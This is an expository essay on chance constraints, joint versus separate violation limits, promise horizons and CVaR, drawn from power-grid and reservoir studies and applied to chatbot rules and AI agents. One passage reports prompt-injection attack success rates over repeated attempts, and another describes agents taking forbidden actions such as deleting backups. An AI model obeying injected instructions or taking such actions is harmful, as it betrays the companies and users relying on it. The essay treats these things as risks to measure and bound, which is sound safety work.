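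These results do not cover language models. A language model's harm score is not a convex function of its weights, and the distribution of its traffic, which mixes ordinary customers with people trying to trick it, probably has several peaks. A developer can still count how many cases in a sample break at least one limit, but has no assurance that training will find the best model among those that comply.

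### A test on a 24-bus power grid

How much the choice of form matters in practice depends on how violations overlap, and there are measurements of this for power grids. In the optimal power flow problem, a grid operator schedules generators to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator and line within its limits. Wind, sunshine and demand differ from the forecast, so the limits hold only with some probability.

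Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, compared the two forms on a standard test grid with 24 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They cut line capacities to 70% and placed random variation at two buses, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 13.1 megawatts and a correlation of 0.2. Every limit received a margin of s standard deviations, with the same s throughout. Their procedure repeats three steps:

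1. Compute the cheapest schedule for the current s.
2. Apply 10,000 random samples to that schedule and measure its violation rate.
3. Raise s if the rate is above the target and lower it if the rate is below, halving the search interval each time.

For individual constraints, the rate in step 2 is the share of samples that break the most frequently broken limit. For a joint constraint, it is the share that break at least one limit. Hou and Roald ran the whole procedure 20 times and checked the final schedules on 100,000 fresh samples. With normally distributed variation, the averages were as follows.

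| Target ε | Joint rate with limits set individually | Generation cost, individual | Generation cost, joint | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.295 | 42,202 | 42,486 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 42,376 | 42,633 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 42,709 | 42,919 | 0.5% |

An operator who allowed each limit a 10% chance of being broken would have seen at least one break in nearly three cases out of ten. Tuning to the joint target reduced that to 10% and raised generation cost by less than 1%. Hou and Roald repeated the test with variation drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions and a uniform one. With a separate target for each limit, at least one limit broke at similar rates, 30.4%, 16.1% and 2.8%. The extra cost of the joint target was somewhat higher than before, at 1.1%, 0.9% and 0.6%.

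The joint form costs more only because it produces a safer schedule. Under either form, the schedule comes from the same family, which has one schedule for each value of s. With a joint target of 0.10, the procedure chose s = 1.90, and the most frequently broken limit was then broken in about 3% of cases. An operator who had set a 3% target for each limit would have got much the same schedule, but could hardly have known in advance that 3% was the figure needed to meet the joint target.

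The union bound would have overstated the margin needed to keep the joint violation probability to 0.10. Hou and Roald's formulation has two generation limits per bus and two limits per line, more than 48 in all. Splitting 0.10 equally among them allows each a violation probability of at most about 0.002, which requires a margin of roughly 2.9 standard deviations. In their results, a margin of 2.8 already reduced the joint violation rate to 0.01. The equal split would therefore have cut the rate to a tenth or less of what the operator allowed and raised the operator's costs.

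This grid is small and has only two sources of variation, so the costs may not carry over to larger grids. The procedure also has no proof about its error. In most cases, the joint rates on fresh samples were very slightly above target.

### Why grid researchers disagree

Many papers on optimal power flow deliberately use individual constraints. Lubin, Dvorkin and Roald (2018), in *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow*, give three reasons. First, individual constraints limit the risk to each component, which helps the operator identify the lines or areas at risk. Second, only a few limits are active, meaning the schedule reaches them, so individual constraints also keep the probability of violating any limit low. Third, joint constraints are "notoriously difficult to enforce" because the available methods were either too conservative or too slow.

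Peña-Ordieres and colleagues argue instead for one constraint on all limits together. They reason that an operator wants to know whether the whole system will stay within its limits, which individual constraints don't strongly guarantee. Tightening the individual constraints until they do can make the schedule needlessly expensive. They concede that individual constraints make it simpler to assign risk to components, and that other researchers have found a low probability of breaking any limit under them. Line Roald is an author of both papers, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound.

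Hou and Roald's figures bear on the second of the three reasons. With more than 48 limits and ε = 0.10, the union bound allows at least one limit to fail in every case, but the actual joint failure rate was only about three times ε. So having few active limits helps a great deal. Whether three times is close enough depends on what the operator was promised. An operator who reads "1% per line" as "1% for the grid" would see over three times as many hours with a violated limit as expected.

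Joint constraints have become easier to enforce, but they are still difficult. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 118-bus grid, where the cheapest schedule for the forecast kept all its limits in only 5.7% of cases. Using 1,000 samples, the algorithm took 36 minutes on average and found schedules that kept all limits in 95% of cases and cost about 6% more than the forecast schedule. An older method, which requires the schedule to meet every limit in a large set of sampled scenarios, took little more than a minute but found no schedule in three of ten attempts. In the other seven, its schedules cost about 12% more than the forecast schedule and kept the limits in about 99.6% of cases, far more often than required.

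### Generators that run out together

The joint rate is low partly because the generators respond to a common cause. If wind farms deliver less than forecast, the grid's automatic control divides the total shortfall among the generators in fixed proportions. Suppose three generators cover 50%, 30% and 20% of any shortfall, and the shortfall exceeds 100 megawatts in 1% of hours. The generators each meet an individual constraint at 1% if they have at least 50, 30 and 20 megawatts in reserve, respectively.

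With exactly these reserves, all three generators run out together when the shortfall passes 100 megawatts. If some have more, the one with the least reserve relative to its share runs out first. Some generator is therefore short only in the hours when the first one is, which are at most 1% of all hours. A wind surplus works the same way in the other direction and adds at most another 1%. *An Uncertainty Management Framework for Integrated Gas-Electric Energy Systems* (Roald, Sundar and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result that individual constraints at ε guarantee a joint constraint at 2ε, however many generators there are. With 100 generators and two limits each, the union bound at 1% per limit would add up to 200%, which guarantees nothing.

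The violations are also mild because they don't overload the generators, which can't physically produce more than their maximum. Roald and colleagues explain that a violation instead means the simple rule for sharing out the shortfall has stopped working and the operator must turn to other controls. Lines, however, can overload. Each carries its own mixture of flows, so two lines can overload in different hours, and their violation probabilities can add up.

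### A list of rules for an AI model

A company with 20 rules for its chatbot can begin by adding up their violation probabilities. If the company would accept that total as the rate of answers that break at least one rule, separate promises are enough, however the violations overlap. For example, 20 rules at 0.01% each add up to 0.2%, well within a joint limit of 1%.

The probabilities can be added only if they refer to the same reference distribution, and they don't if developers test each rule on its own set of prompts. Suppose each of the 20 rules applies only to its own twentieth of the questions, and the chatbot breaks it in 1% of those. Then 1% of all answers break a rule, whereas adding the probabilities would give 20%. Separate promises like these are as good as a joint one if each question falls under a single rule.

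Even if the total is too high, separate promises are adequate when the rules fail together, like the generators. This could happen if nearly all violations came from trick prompts that switch off the model's caution altogether, but the company should measure this before relying on it. Separate promises are also adequate for someone who depends on only one rule, such as the employee responsible for customer data.

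Separate promises for each limit are misleading when a single broken rule spoils the whole result. Consider a model that works through tasks in a company's files, with 20 forbidden actions such as deleting backups or emailing documents to outsiders. Even if the model complies with each rule in at least 99% of tasks, it could break a rule in as many as one task in five. The company needs the joint rate, which is the share of tasks in which the model breaks no rules. It can estimate this from the same test by checking every task against all 20 rules and counting the tasks that break at least one, which takes more grading but no more tasks.

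A joint promise alone also has a weakness, because it counts violations of all rules equally. A chatbot that satisfies a joint 1% limit might recommend dangerous doses 1% of the time and never give stray legal advice. The company can fix this by keeping the joint limit and adding a much tighter individual limit, perhaps 0.01%, for each of the few rules whose violation could kill someone.

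## Setting the period the promise covers

A promise about single actions gets weaker as the number of actions grows. Suppose an AI agent works through a company's files and has a probability ε of taking a forbidden action at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it takes none in n steps is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

| Violation probability per action | No violation in 100 actions | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
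|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the constraint, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 actions without a violation. Raising that to 99% requires a violation chance of about 1 in a million per action, which is a hundred times lower.

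### What correlation changes

Actions in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its permissions at step 50 will probably act on the mistake again at step 60. As with the chatbot's 20 rules, this dependence leaves the average number of violations per run at nε but changes how many runs contain at least one.

If an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 actions, a run of 10,000 actions contains one violation on average, but the share of runs with no violations depends on how the violations are distributed. Suppose the agent misreads its permissions in 1% of runs, breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 actions in those runs, and never breaks one otherwise. About 99% of runs then have no violations, and each of the others has about 100. Suppose instead that the agent's only violation is deleting a log it should keep, during a clean-up step at the end of every run. The rate per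 action is still 1 in 10,000, but every run contains a violation.

The company has to count whole runs to tell these agents apart. If it can't, it can still rely on the per-action figure of 1 in a million. By the union bound, this gives at least a 99% chance of no violation over 10,000 actions, however the violations are correlated.

### Two reservoirs over eight hours

For a long time, many operators of hydroelectric reservoirs set a separate probability for each time step. Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues (2009) tested what this achieves over a whole planning period in *On probabilistic constraints induced by rectangular sets and multivariate normal distributions*.

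Their model has two connected reservoirs. Water released from the upper one drives two turbines and flows into the lower one, which is much smaller and has one turbine. The operator fixes all releases in advance for eight hours, divided into 32 intervals of 15 minutes, and earns more by releasing water when electricity prices are high. Inflows are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2.5% and 2% of their means, and are correlated over time. Each reservoir has a minimum and a maximum level in every interval, which makes 128 limits.

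Van Ackooij and colleagues computed four plans. The first is based on average inflows. The second requires each limit to hold with 90% probability in each interval, and the third requires all the limits to hold together over the eight hours with 90% probability. The fourth maximizes that joint probability, regardless of profit. They then applied each plan to 100 simulated inflows.

| Plan | Simulations that broke a limit | Calculated probability of keeping all limits | Profit |
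|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflows | 100 | 0.00 | 5,118,385 |
| 90% for each limit and interval | 68 | 0.32 | 4,954,845 |
| 90% for the whole period | 10 | 0.90 | 4,803,072 |
| Highest possible probability | 6 | 0.95 | 3,135,163 |

Under the second plan, at most about 10% of the simulations broke a given limit in any one interval, as promised. But different simulations broke limits at different times, so over the eight hours two thirds of them broke at least one. The joint plan reduced this to 10%, with only 3% less profit.

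No schedule of releases fixed in advance can keep all the limits over these eight hours with a probability above 95%, so an operator could not keep a promise of 99%. The fourth plan reaches this maximum but earns about a third less than the joint plan.

The joint plan is harder to compute because it depends on the probability that 64 correlated quantities all stay within their ranges. Existing programs could estimate this probability, but an optimiser also needs to know how it changes when a bound moves. Van Ackooij and colleagues proved a formula for this:

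change in probability per unit increase in bᵢ = fᵢ(bᵢ) × P(all other quantities are in range, given ξᵢ = bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the upper bound on the quantity ξᵢ, and fᵢ is the density of ξᵢ. Raising the bound slightly adds the cases in which ξᵢ lies just above the old bound and every other quantity is in range. The second factor is the same kind of probability with one fewer quantity, so the same program can compute it.

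### A hydro valley where the gap was smaller

The separate promises came much closer to the joint one in van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues' *Joint Chance Constrained Programming for Hydro Reservoir Management* (2014). It modeled a realistic valley with several reservoirs over 24 two-hour steps and required a probability of 80%. Snowmelt made the inflows into two upper reservoirs random. In the first inflow model, each step carried over 90% of the previous step's deviation from normal. Out of 100 simulations, 29 broke a limit under separate constraints and 20 under the joint constraint. With a more complicated inflow model, the figures were 35 and 20. The joint plans earned 0.5% less than the separate ones with the first model and 0.8% less with the second.

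We can compare the two studies by how many independent limits would have produced the same result. In the earlier study, everything stayed within limits 32% of the time, as would happen with about 11 independent limits, each held with 90% probability. In the later study, the results of 71% and 65% correspond to between one and a half and two independent limits at 80% each. Both counts are far below the number of limits in the models, because most limits are never close to being broken and a reservoir that is too full at 3:00 is usually still too full at 3:15.

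Van Ackooij and colleagues concluded from the second study that separate constraints are not useful, because the operator has no control over the number of violations in a period. That seems right as a point about guarantees. The joint failure rate was less than twice the target in the valley but nearly seven times the target in the two reservoirs. An operator can't tell these cases apart from the separate constraints alone, and has to simulate the whole period to find the joint failure rate.

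They also tried a plan that withstands every inflow in a chosen set, sized to contain about 80% of outcomes. It was overcautious, with no violations in one version and four in the other. No such plan existed when the required probability was above about 85%.

### Fixing decisions in advance or adapting them

In both studies, the operator fixes every release at the start. Real operators see how much water has arrived and can respond, either by making a new plan at each step or by choosing a rule at the start that bases each release on what they have observed by then. With a rule, they can calculate one probability for the whole period, because they know the rule in advance even though they don't know the releases.

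The oldest such rule for reservoirs comes from *The linear decision rule in reservoir management and design* (Revelle, Joeres and Kirby, 1969). It sets the release in each season equal to the storage at the start of the season minus a number b, which the planner chooses for that season. If b is 70, the operator releases 30 units when the reservoir starts with 100, and 50 when it starts with 120. Either way, 70 units remain, so the next season starts with 70 plus the inflow during this one.

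This keeps forecast errors from building up. Under a fixed schedule, storage depends on every inflow since the start. After 16 seasons with independent and equally variable inflows, its standard deviation is four times that of a single season's inflow. Under the linear rule, storage depends only on the latest season's inflow. The variation passes into the releases instead:

release = last season's inflow + last season's b − this season's b

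Each limit therefore involves one random quantity, which the planner can replace with a quantile. Suppose the release must be at least 20 with 90% probability, last season's b was 70, and inflow exceeds 25 in 90% of seasons. Then this season's b can be at most 25 + 70 − 20 = 75. The conditions are all linear in b, so a planner can find the best values with linear programming, which was already standard in 1969.

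Researchers soon proposed variants. Loucks and Dorfman (1975), in *An evaluation of some linear decision rules in chance‐Constrained models*, compared several linear rules by optimisation and simulation. They noted that any of these rules lets a planner commit to releases well ahead and estimate the maximum probability of failing to deliver. Their own variant also accounts for the coming inflow, which it assumes is known. Houck and Datta (1981), in *Performance Evaluation of a Stochastic Optimization Model for Reservoir Design and Management*, reported that this variant needs a smaller reservoir than the original rule to meet the same requirements.

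Houck and Datta tested a different extension, with one value of b after a wet season and another after a dry one, on a hypothetical reservoir on the Gunpowder River in Maryland. The year had two six-month seasons. Three requirements, on minimum release, minimum storage and maximum storage, each had to hold with 90% probability in each season, so the failure rates could add up to as much as 30%. The original rule called for a capacity of 264.6 million cubic metres, 38% more than the 192.0 million the two-value rule needed. In a simulation of 80 years, the failure rates added up to 16% under the original rule and 34% under the two-value rule, so much of the original rule's extra capacity went into keeping failures below the 30% allowed. The test was fairly easy, because the simulation used the same historical flows from which Houck and Datta had estimated the distributions.

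Each of these promises covers one season at a time. If the seasons were independent, a rule that fully used its 10% allowance for short releases would have only a 12% chance of getting through ten years without a short release. Guigues and Henrion (2016) observe in *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* that reservoir planners had used linear rules with separate constraints of this kind since 1969.

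### Dynamic chance constraints

A dynamic chance constraint combines adaptation with a single promise for the whole period. Andrieu, Henrion and Römisch (2010), in *A model for dynamic chance constraints in hydro power reservoir management*, let each release be any function of the inflows seen so far:

x₁, x₂(ξ₁), x₃(ξ₁, ξ₂), …, x_T(ξ₁, …, ξ_{T−1})

Here ξₜ is the inflow in period t, and the operator has to choose xₜ before seeing it. The constraint requires a probability of at least p that the water level stays within its limits in all T periods. If each xₜ is a constant function, the operator follows a fixed schedule.

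Their main example has two periods. The level must stay between 1 and 3 units throughout with a probability of at least 90%, and inflow in each period averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Starting from a level of 1.6, the best fixed schedule earns an expected profit of 9.89, and the best adaptive policy earns 11.83, about 20% more. Both give the same guarantee. When Andrieu and colleagues ran each on 1,000 simulated inflows, the level stayed within its limits throughout in about 900 of them. The operator gains the extra profit only by waiting to see the first inflow before choosing the second release.

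The best policies in this example were often far from linear, so the linear rule loses some profit. To find these policies, Andrieu and colleagues divided the range of the first inflow into intervals and chose a separate release for each. Five intervals brought the profit within 0.08% of the true value. But each additional period multiplies the number of releases by the number of intervals. With five intervals and the 32 periods of the earlier study, the last period alone would require 5³¹ releases, or about 5 × 10²¹.

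Guigues and Henrion put the practical limit of this approach at three or four periods. They returned to linear rules, this time under a joint constraint. A linear rule can produce an impossible release, such as more water than a turbine can take, so they adjusted any such release to fit the physical limits. The promised probability then applies only to limits that can be broken, such as the space an operator keeps free for floods.

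### A promise renewed every hour

The other way to adapt is to plan again at each step, which engineers call a rolling horizon. The controller plans ahead from the current state, carries out only the first decision, and repeats the process an hour later with new information. This usually improves decisions, but the probability attached to it is easy to misread.

Suppose a controller ensures each hour that the next hour will pass without a violation with probability 95%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the controller permits 8,760 × 0.05 = 438 violating hours on average, however the hours are correlated, because averages add. If the hours are independent, the probability of a day without a violation is 29%, and the probability of a year without one is about 1 in 10¹⁹⁵. The controller still meets its constraint every hour, because the constraint applies to each hour separately and not to the year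 as a whole.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. Suppose the controller requires a 95% probability of meeting the constraint throughout the next 24 hours, but makes a new plan every hour. Each plan may place nearly all of its 5% risk of violation in the first hour, which is the only hour the controller carries out. The next plan is then allowed another 5%. The guaranteed ceiling is still 438 violating hours a year, although a controller that spread the risk evenly over each plan would have about 18.

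A promise about the whole year requires a limit on the total risk over the year. The simplest way to stay within a 5% limit is to allow each hour an equal share, 0.05/8,760, or about 1 in 175,000. The controller can also vary the hourly share as conditions change, allowing more risk in a flood and less in calm weather. The promise holds as long as the violation probabilities it accepts, each calculated from the information available at the time, never add up to more than 5% over the year.

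The controller can't refill its risk budget after a period without violations. Suppose it plans for a 2.5% probability of violation in each half of the year but, after a first half without one, allows 5% in the second. Calculated from the start of the year, the probability of a violation during the year rises from about 5% to 7.4%. The original plan already included a 97.5% chance of no violation in the first half, so that outcome doesn't justify allowing more risk in the second.

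### AI agents

The same agent can look very safe or very unsafe depending on the period the promise covers. Suppose it takes 200 actions per task and completes 50 tasks a day, and each action has an independent 1 in a million chance of a violation.

| Period | Actions | Probability of no violation |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 200 | 99.98% |
| One day | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| One year | 3,650,000 | 2.6% |

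An employee who hands over one task wants the first figure, and whoever is responsible for the company's systems over the year wants the last. The right period also depends on how lasting the damage is. If the violation is an email with the wrong tone, an hourly or daily rate is probably informative enough, since each violation does about the same harm and the harm adds up. If the violation is deleting the only backup, a single one may ruin the company, so the promise should cover the whole time the agent has access.

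If the company can't promise a year without violations, it can promise a limit on their number. The agent above averages 3.65 violations a year, and the probability of seven or fewer is about 97%. This promise depends much more on independence than the average does, because a single bad run could produce a hundred violations.

An agent's permissions can follow a rule, as the reservoir's releases do. The company might let the agent act freely until a monitor flags something, then require approval for every deletion. It can then estimate the probability of a clean task by running many whole tasks with the rule in place. But if it resets the permissions and a 99% promise at the start of every task, then, as with the hourly controller, it has no 99% promise for the year as a whole.

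### Users who try again

A chatbot user can keep trying to get a forbidden answer until an attempt works. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At any fixed rate above zero, success becomes almost certain with enough attempts, so a promise that a user is unlikely to ever get a forbidden answer needs a cap on the number of attempts.

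Real attempts are correlated, and the effect is visible in figures Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The figures cover attempts to make the model follow malicious instructions planted in material it reads. The middle column gives the measured success rates, and the last column gives the rates calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

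| Attempts | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Attackers with ten attempts succeeded nearly as often as they would if attempts were independent, but attackers with 100 succeeded much less often than that. The likely reason is that some targets are easy and fall early, while others resist almost everything. This helps the developer, since 37% of targets survived 100 attempts, when independence would predict fewer than 1%. It also means that nobody could have calculated the result for 100 attempts from the result for one. On these tests, "safe with probability at least 95%" would have been true of one attempt, but the figure for 100 attempts would have been 37%.

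## Accounting for how bad a violation is

The chance constraints described so far limit the probability of a violation but not its size. Suppose policy A has a 1% chance of losing 10, policy B has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and neither loses anything otherwise. Both keep the loss below 5 with probability 0.99, so a chance constraint with p = 0.99 accepts both. A limit on the average loss over the worst 5% of cases can distinguish them, because that average is 2 for A and 200 for B.

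### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst ε share of cases. With ε = 0.05, VaR is zero for both policies, because each loses nothing in 99% of cases. The worst 5% of cases is made up of the 1% with a loss and another 4% without one. CVaR is therefore 0.01 × 10/0.05 = 2 for A and 0.01 × 1,000/0.05 = 200 for B.

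Averaging over exactly 5% of cases matters. If we averaged all losses at or above VaR, we would include every case, since no loss is below zero. If we averaged only the losses above VaR, we would get 10 and 1,000. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) deals with distributions like these, in which a single value can carry a lot of probability. Such distributions are common in practice because planners often work from a list of scenarios or a finite sample.

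CVaR also has a formula that doesn't require finding VaR first:

CVaR(L) = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊]/ε }

Here L is the loss, η (eta) is a trial threshold, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For policy B, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 0.01 × 1,000/0.05 = 200. A threshold of 500 gives 500 + 0.01 × 500/0.05 = 600, and a threshold of −10 gives 390. The minimum is 200, which occurs at η = 0. The same calculation for policy A gives 2.

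Raising η by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(L > η)/ε times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as P(L > η) is greater than ε, so the best threshold is VaR. At that threshold, the expression equals VaR plus the average excess over it among the worst ε share of cases, which is CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* uses this to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time for investment portfolios, treating η as one more decision variable.

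### Risks that don't add up

Adding up the VaRs of separate risks can also understate their combined VaR. Suppose a company runs two services that fail independently, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100. At ε = 0.05, each has a VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the two together is 100.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. Stated for losses, they are:

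- If one plan never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- The risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth, as the example of the two services shows. CVaR has all four. Each service has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. For the two together, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.16% in which both fail and 4.84% in which only one does, so CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 ≈ 103, well below the sum of their separate CVaRs, 160.

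The fourth property lets a company set limits for separate teams and add them up. If each of two services keeps its CVaR within 80, their combined CVaR is at most 160, even if the services always fail together. Limits on VaR don't bound the total this way, and a team could meet one by splitting a risky service into two smaller ones.

### Why a limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint

Let g be the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit. In the worst ε share of cases, g is at least VaR, so its average over those cases, CVaR, is also at least VaR. If CVaR is at or below zero, VaR is too, and the chance constraint holds.

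Nemirovski and Shapiro arrived at CVaR by looking for a convex replacement for the chance constraint. A violation count uses a step function, which is 0 when g ≤ 0 and 1 when g > 0. They replaced the step with a function ψ (psi) that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, equals 1 at zero and is greater than 1 above zero. Such a function is never below the step, so for any positive scale t,

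P(g > 0) ≤ E[ψ(g/t)]

A plan that keeps the right side at or below ε therefore satisfies the chance constraint. If g is convex in the decision, the new constraint is too, so an optimiser can handle it more easily than a count of violations.

The lower ψ is, the closer the bound. But a convex function never falls below its tangent, so ψ(z) is at least 1 + az, where a is its slope at zero. It is also at least zero. The lowest possible choice is therefore max(1 + az, 0), and a can be set to 1 because changing it only changes the scale t. With this function, the constraint becomes E[max(1 + g/t, 0)] ≤ ε. Multiplying by t/ε and rearranging gives

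−t + E[(g + t)₊]/ε ≤ 0

This is the formula for CVaR with η = −t, so CVaR(g) ≤ 0 is the least conservative constraint of this kind, as Nemirovski (2012) says in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*.

The CVaR constraint can still be much stricter than the chance constraint. The oil supplier from earlier needs 116,400 barrels to keep the chance of a shortage to 5%. Keeping the CVaR of the shortfall at or below zero, with the same ε, takes 120,600 barrels and reduces that chance to about 2%. If the supplier only cares how often it runs short, the only benefit of requiring the extra 4,200 barrels is that the problem becomes convex.

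CVaR is also hard to calculate exactly for most distributions, so planners usually estimate it from samples. Geng and Xie warn that meeting the estimated constraint may not guarantee the chance constraint. They report that it does with enough samples, but that nobody knows exactly how many are enough.

### A ramp in place of a count

A fixed ramp gives a simpler test. Suppose the loss should stay at or below τ (tau), and each case is scored by

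max(1 + β(L − τ), 0)

where β is the slope. A loss exactly at the limit scores 1, a loss below τ − 1/β scores 0, and larger losses score more than 1. If the average score is at most ε, the CVaR of L is at most τ.

The proof takes three steps. Let η = τ − 1/β, so that the ramp equals β(L − η)₊. If its average is at most ε, then E[(L − η)₊]/ε is at most 1/β. It follows that

η + E[(L − η)₊]/ε ≤ (τ − 1/β) + 1/β = τ

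CVaR is the minimum of the left side over all values of η, so it can't exceed τ either.

With τ = 5 and β = 0.2, a loss of 10 scores 2 and a loss of 1,000 scores 200. Policy A averages 0.02 and passes at ε = 0.05, while policy B averages 2 and fails. The slope β must be chosen carefully, because at β = 10 a loss of 10 scores 51, so A averages 0.51 and fails, although its CVaR is only 2. Nemirovski notes that the slope makes no difference if the optimiser can also adjust the scale. A language-model fine-tuning method described later trains on a ramp like this.

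### Entropic risk and integrated chance constraints

The exponential function also satisfies Nemirovski and Shapiro's conditions for ψ, and it leads to the entropic risk:

ρ(L) = ln E[exp(θL)]/θ

The positive number θ (theta) sets how heavily large losses count. With θ = 0.01, policy A has an entropic risk of about 0.11, close to its average loss of 0.1. Policy B has an entropic risk of about 540, although its average loss is 10.

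The chance constraint holds if ρ(g) + ln(1/ε)/θ ≤ 0 for some θ. This condition is stricter than the CVaR limit, as the oil supplier's figures at ε = 0.05 show.

| Requirement | Margin in standard deviations | Stock (barrels) | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1.64 | 116,400 | 5% |
| CVaR at most zero | 2.06 | 120,600 | 2.0% |
| Exponential bound, best θ | 2.45 | 124,500 | 0.7% |

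Its advantage is that a planner can often calculate it without simulation. When a loss is a sum of independent parts, the logarithms add, so the planner can handle each part separately. Nemirovski considers this important for very small ε, such as 1 in 100,000 or less. Engineers often need values this small, and estimating CVaR by simulation is impractical at that level. The bound depends on ε only through ln(1/ε), which rises from 4.6 when ε is 1 in 100 to 13.8 when ε is 1 in a million.

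Choosing the best θ gives the entropic value at risk, which *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests as a future measure of language model safety. For a fixed θ, entropic risk lacks the third of Artzner and colleagues' properties, because doubling every loss can far more than double the risk. It is also infinite for some heavy-tailed distributions, whatever θ is.

An integrated chance constraint is simpler. It caps the average excess over the limit τ, E[(L − τ)₊] ≤ b. It is called integrated because this average equals the integral of P(L > s) over all s above τ, which adds up the violation probabilities for τ and every laxer limit. With a limit of 5, the average excess is 0.05 for policy A and 9.95 for policy B. The oil supplier with 116,400 barrels has an average shortage of about 210 barrels across all winters, or about 4,200 across only the winters with a shortage.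 Grid planners use this type of measure when they count unserved energy.

A bound on the average excess suits harm that grows in proportion to the excess, such as the cost of buying emergency oil, but it doesn't limit how often violations occur. A policy that exceeded the limit by 0.05 every time would have the same average excess as policy A.

### When frequency is enough

Some engineers have good reasons to limit only how often violations occur. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, considered CVaR for overloaded power lines but argued for a plain chance constraint. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may eventually touch a tree or another line and trip, meaning that it goes out of service. The longer it stays overheated, the more likely this becomes. Ideally, a constraint would limit the fraction of time each line spends overloaded, but that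 would require modelling how the grid changes from minute to minute, so Bienstock et al. limited the probability of an overload instead.

They tested this on a model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the US Pacific Northwest, which has 2,866 lines and 18 wind sources. Under the standard schedule, which ignores variation in the wind, eight lines had a substantial chance of overload: 4% for some, around 10% for others, and about 50% for two. A schedule that limited each line's chance of overload to 1% fixed all eight and took only seconds to compute.

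The argument isn't conclusive, because Bienstock and colleagues also say that the size of an overload affects how fast a line heats. But they modelled wind variation as normally distributed, and under that assumption accounting for severity adds little. The oil supplier's table shows that, for a normal distribution, a CVaR limit at 5% requires the same margin as a chance constraint at about 2%, so an operator worried about large overloads could choose a smaller ε instead. This stops working when the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, and Bienstock and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out large, sudden changes in wind.

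Measuring severity also adds nothing when all violations are equally bad. If the only violation is an AI agent leaking a password, we can score a leak as 1 and anything else as 0. If leaks occur in at most a share ε of cases, the CVaR is just the leak rate divided by ε. Severity does matter for the medicine chatbot, whose violations range from an unhelpful remark to a fatal dose.

### Putting a number on harm

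A chance constraint requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, while CVaR requires a harm score for every answer in the tail. The choice of scores can change which model looks safer. Suppose the worst 5% of one chatbot's answers all score 0.6. In a second chatbot's worst 5%, four fifths score 0.5 and one fifth score 0.9, so the average is 0.58 and the second chatbot looks slightly safer. Now suppose a doctor decides that scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to injuries of severity 1, 2 and 50. The tail average is then 2 for the first chatbot and 10.8 for the second, so the first looks safer. Both scales put the answers in the same order, so a chance constraint gives the same result on either scale if the line falls between the same two answers.

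Automatic harm scores have this problem because they lack a natural scale. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace but acceptable in historical research. Their answer is to treat human ratings as the true measure of harm and use the automatic score only as a filter. The filter discards answers above a threshold, and the method sets this threshold as follows:

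1. Generate several answers to each prompt, and collect human and automatic scores for all of them.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the answers whose automatic score is below it, and record the worst human score among them. If none remain, the model declines to answer and the score is zero.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst scores over all prompts, and add a margin of 1.64 standard errors, for 95% confidence.
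4. Choose the loosest threshold for which this upper estimate is within the target there and at every stricter threshold.

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic language, and generated 40 answers to each with Llama 2 7B. They set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They controlled the average over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases (the CVaR), with targets from 0.15 to 0.35, and the measured CVaR stayed within the target in each setting. Two older methods also met the targets but were stricter than necessary, so the model had to generate more answers before one passed the filter. The better the automatic scores agreed with the human ones, the fewer answers the model had to generate.

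The experiment, however, used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters. Versions of that classifier retrained on biased data supplied the automatic scores, and their correlations with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the statistics than for the idea that people can rate harm on a consistent scale. The 95% confidence also depends on having a large sample and applies only to prompts from the same distribution.

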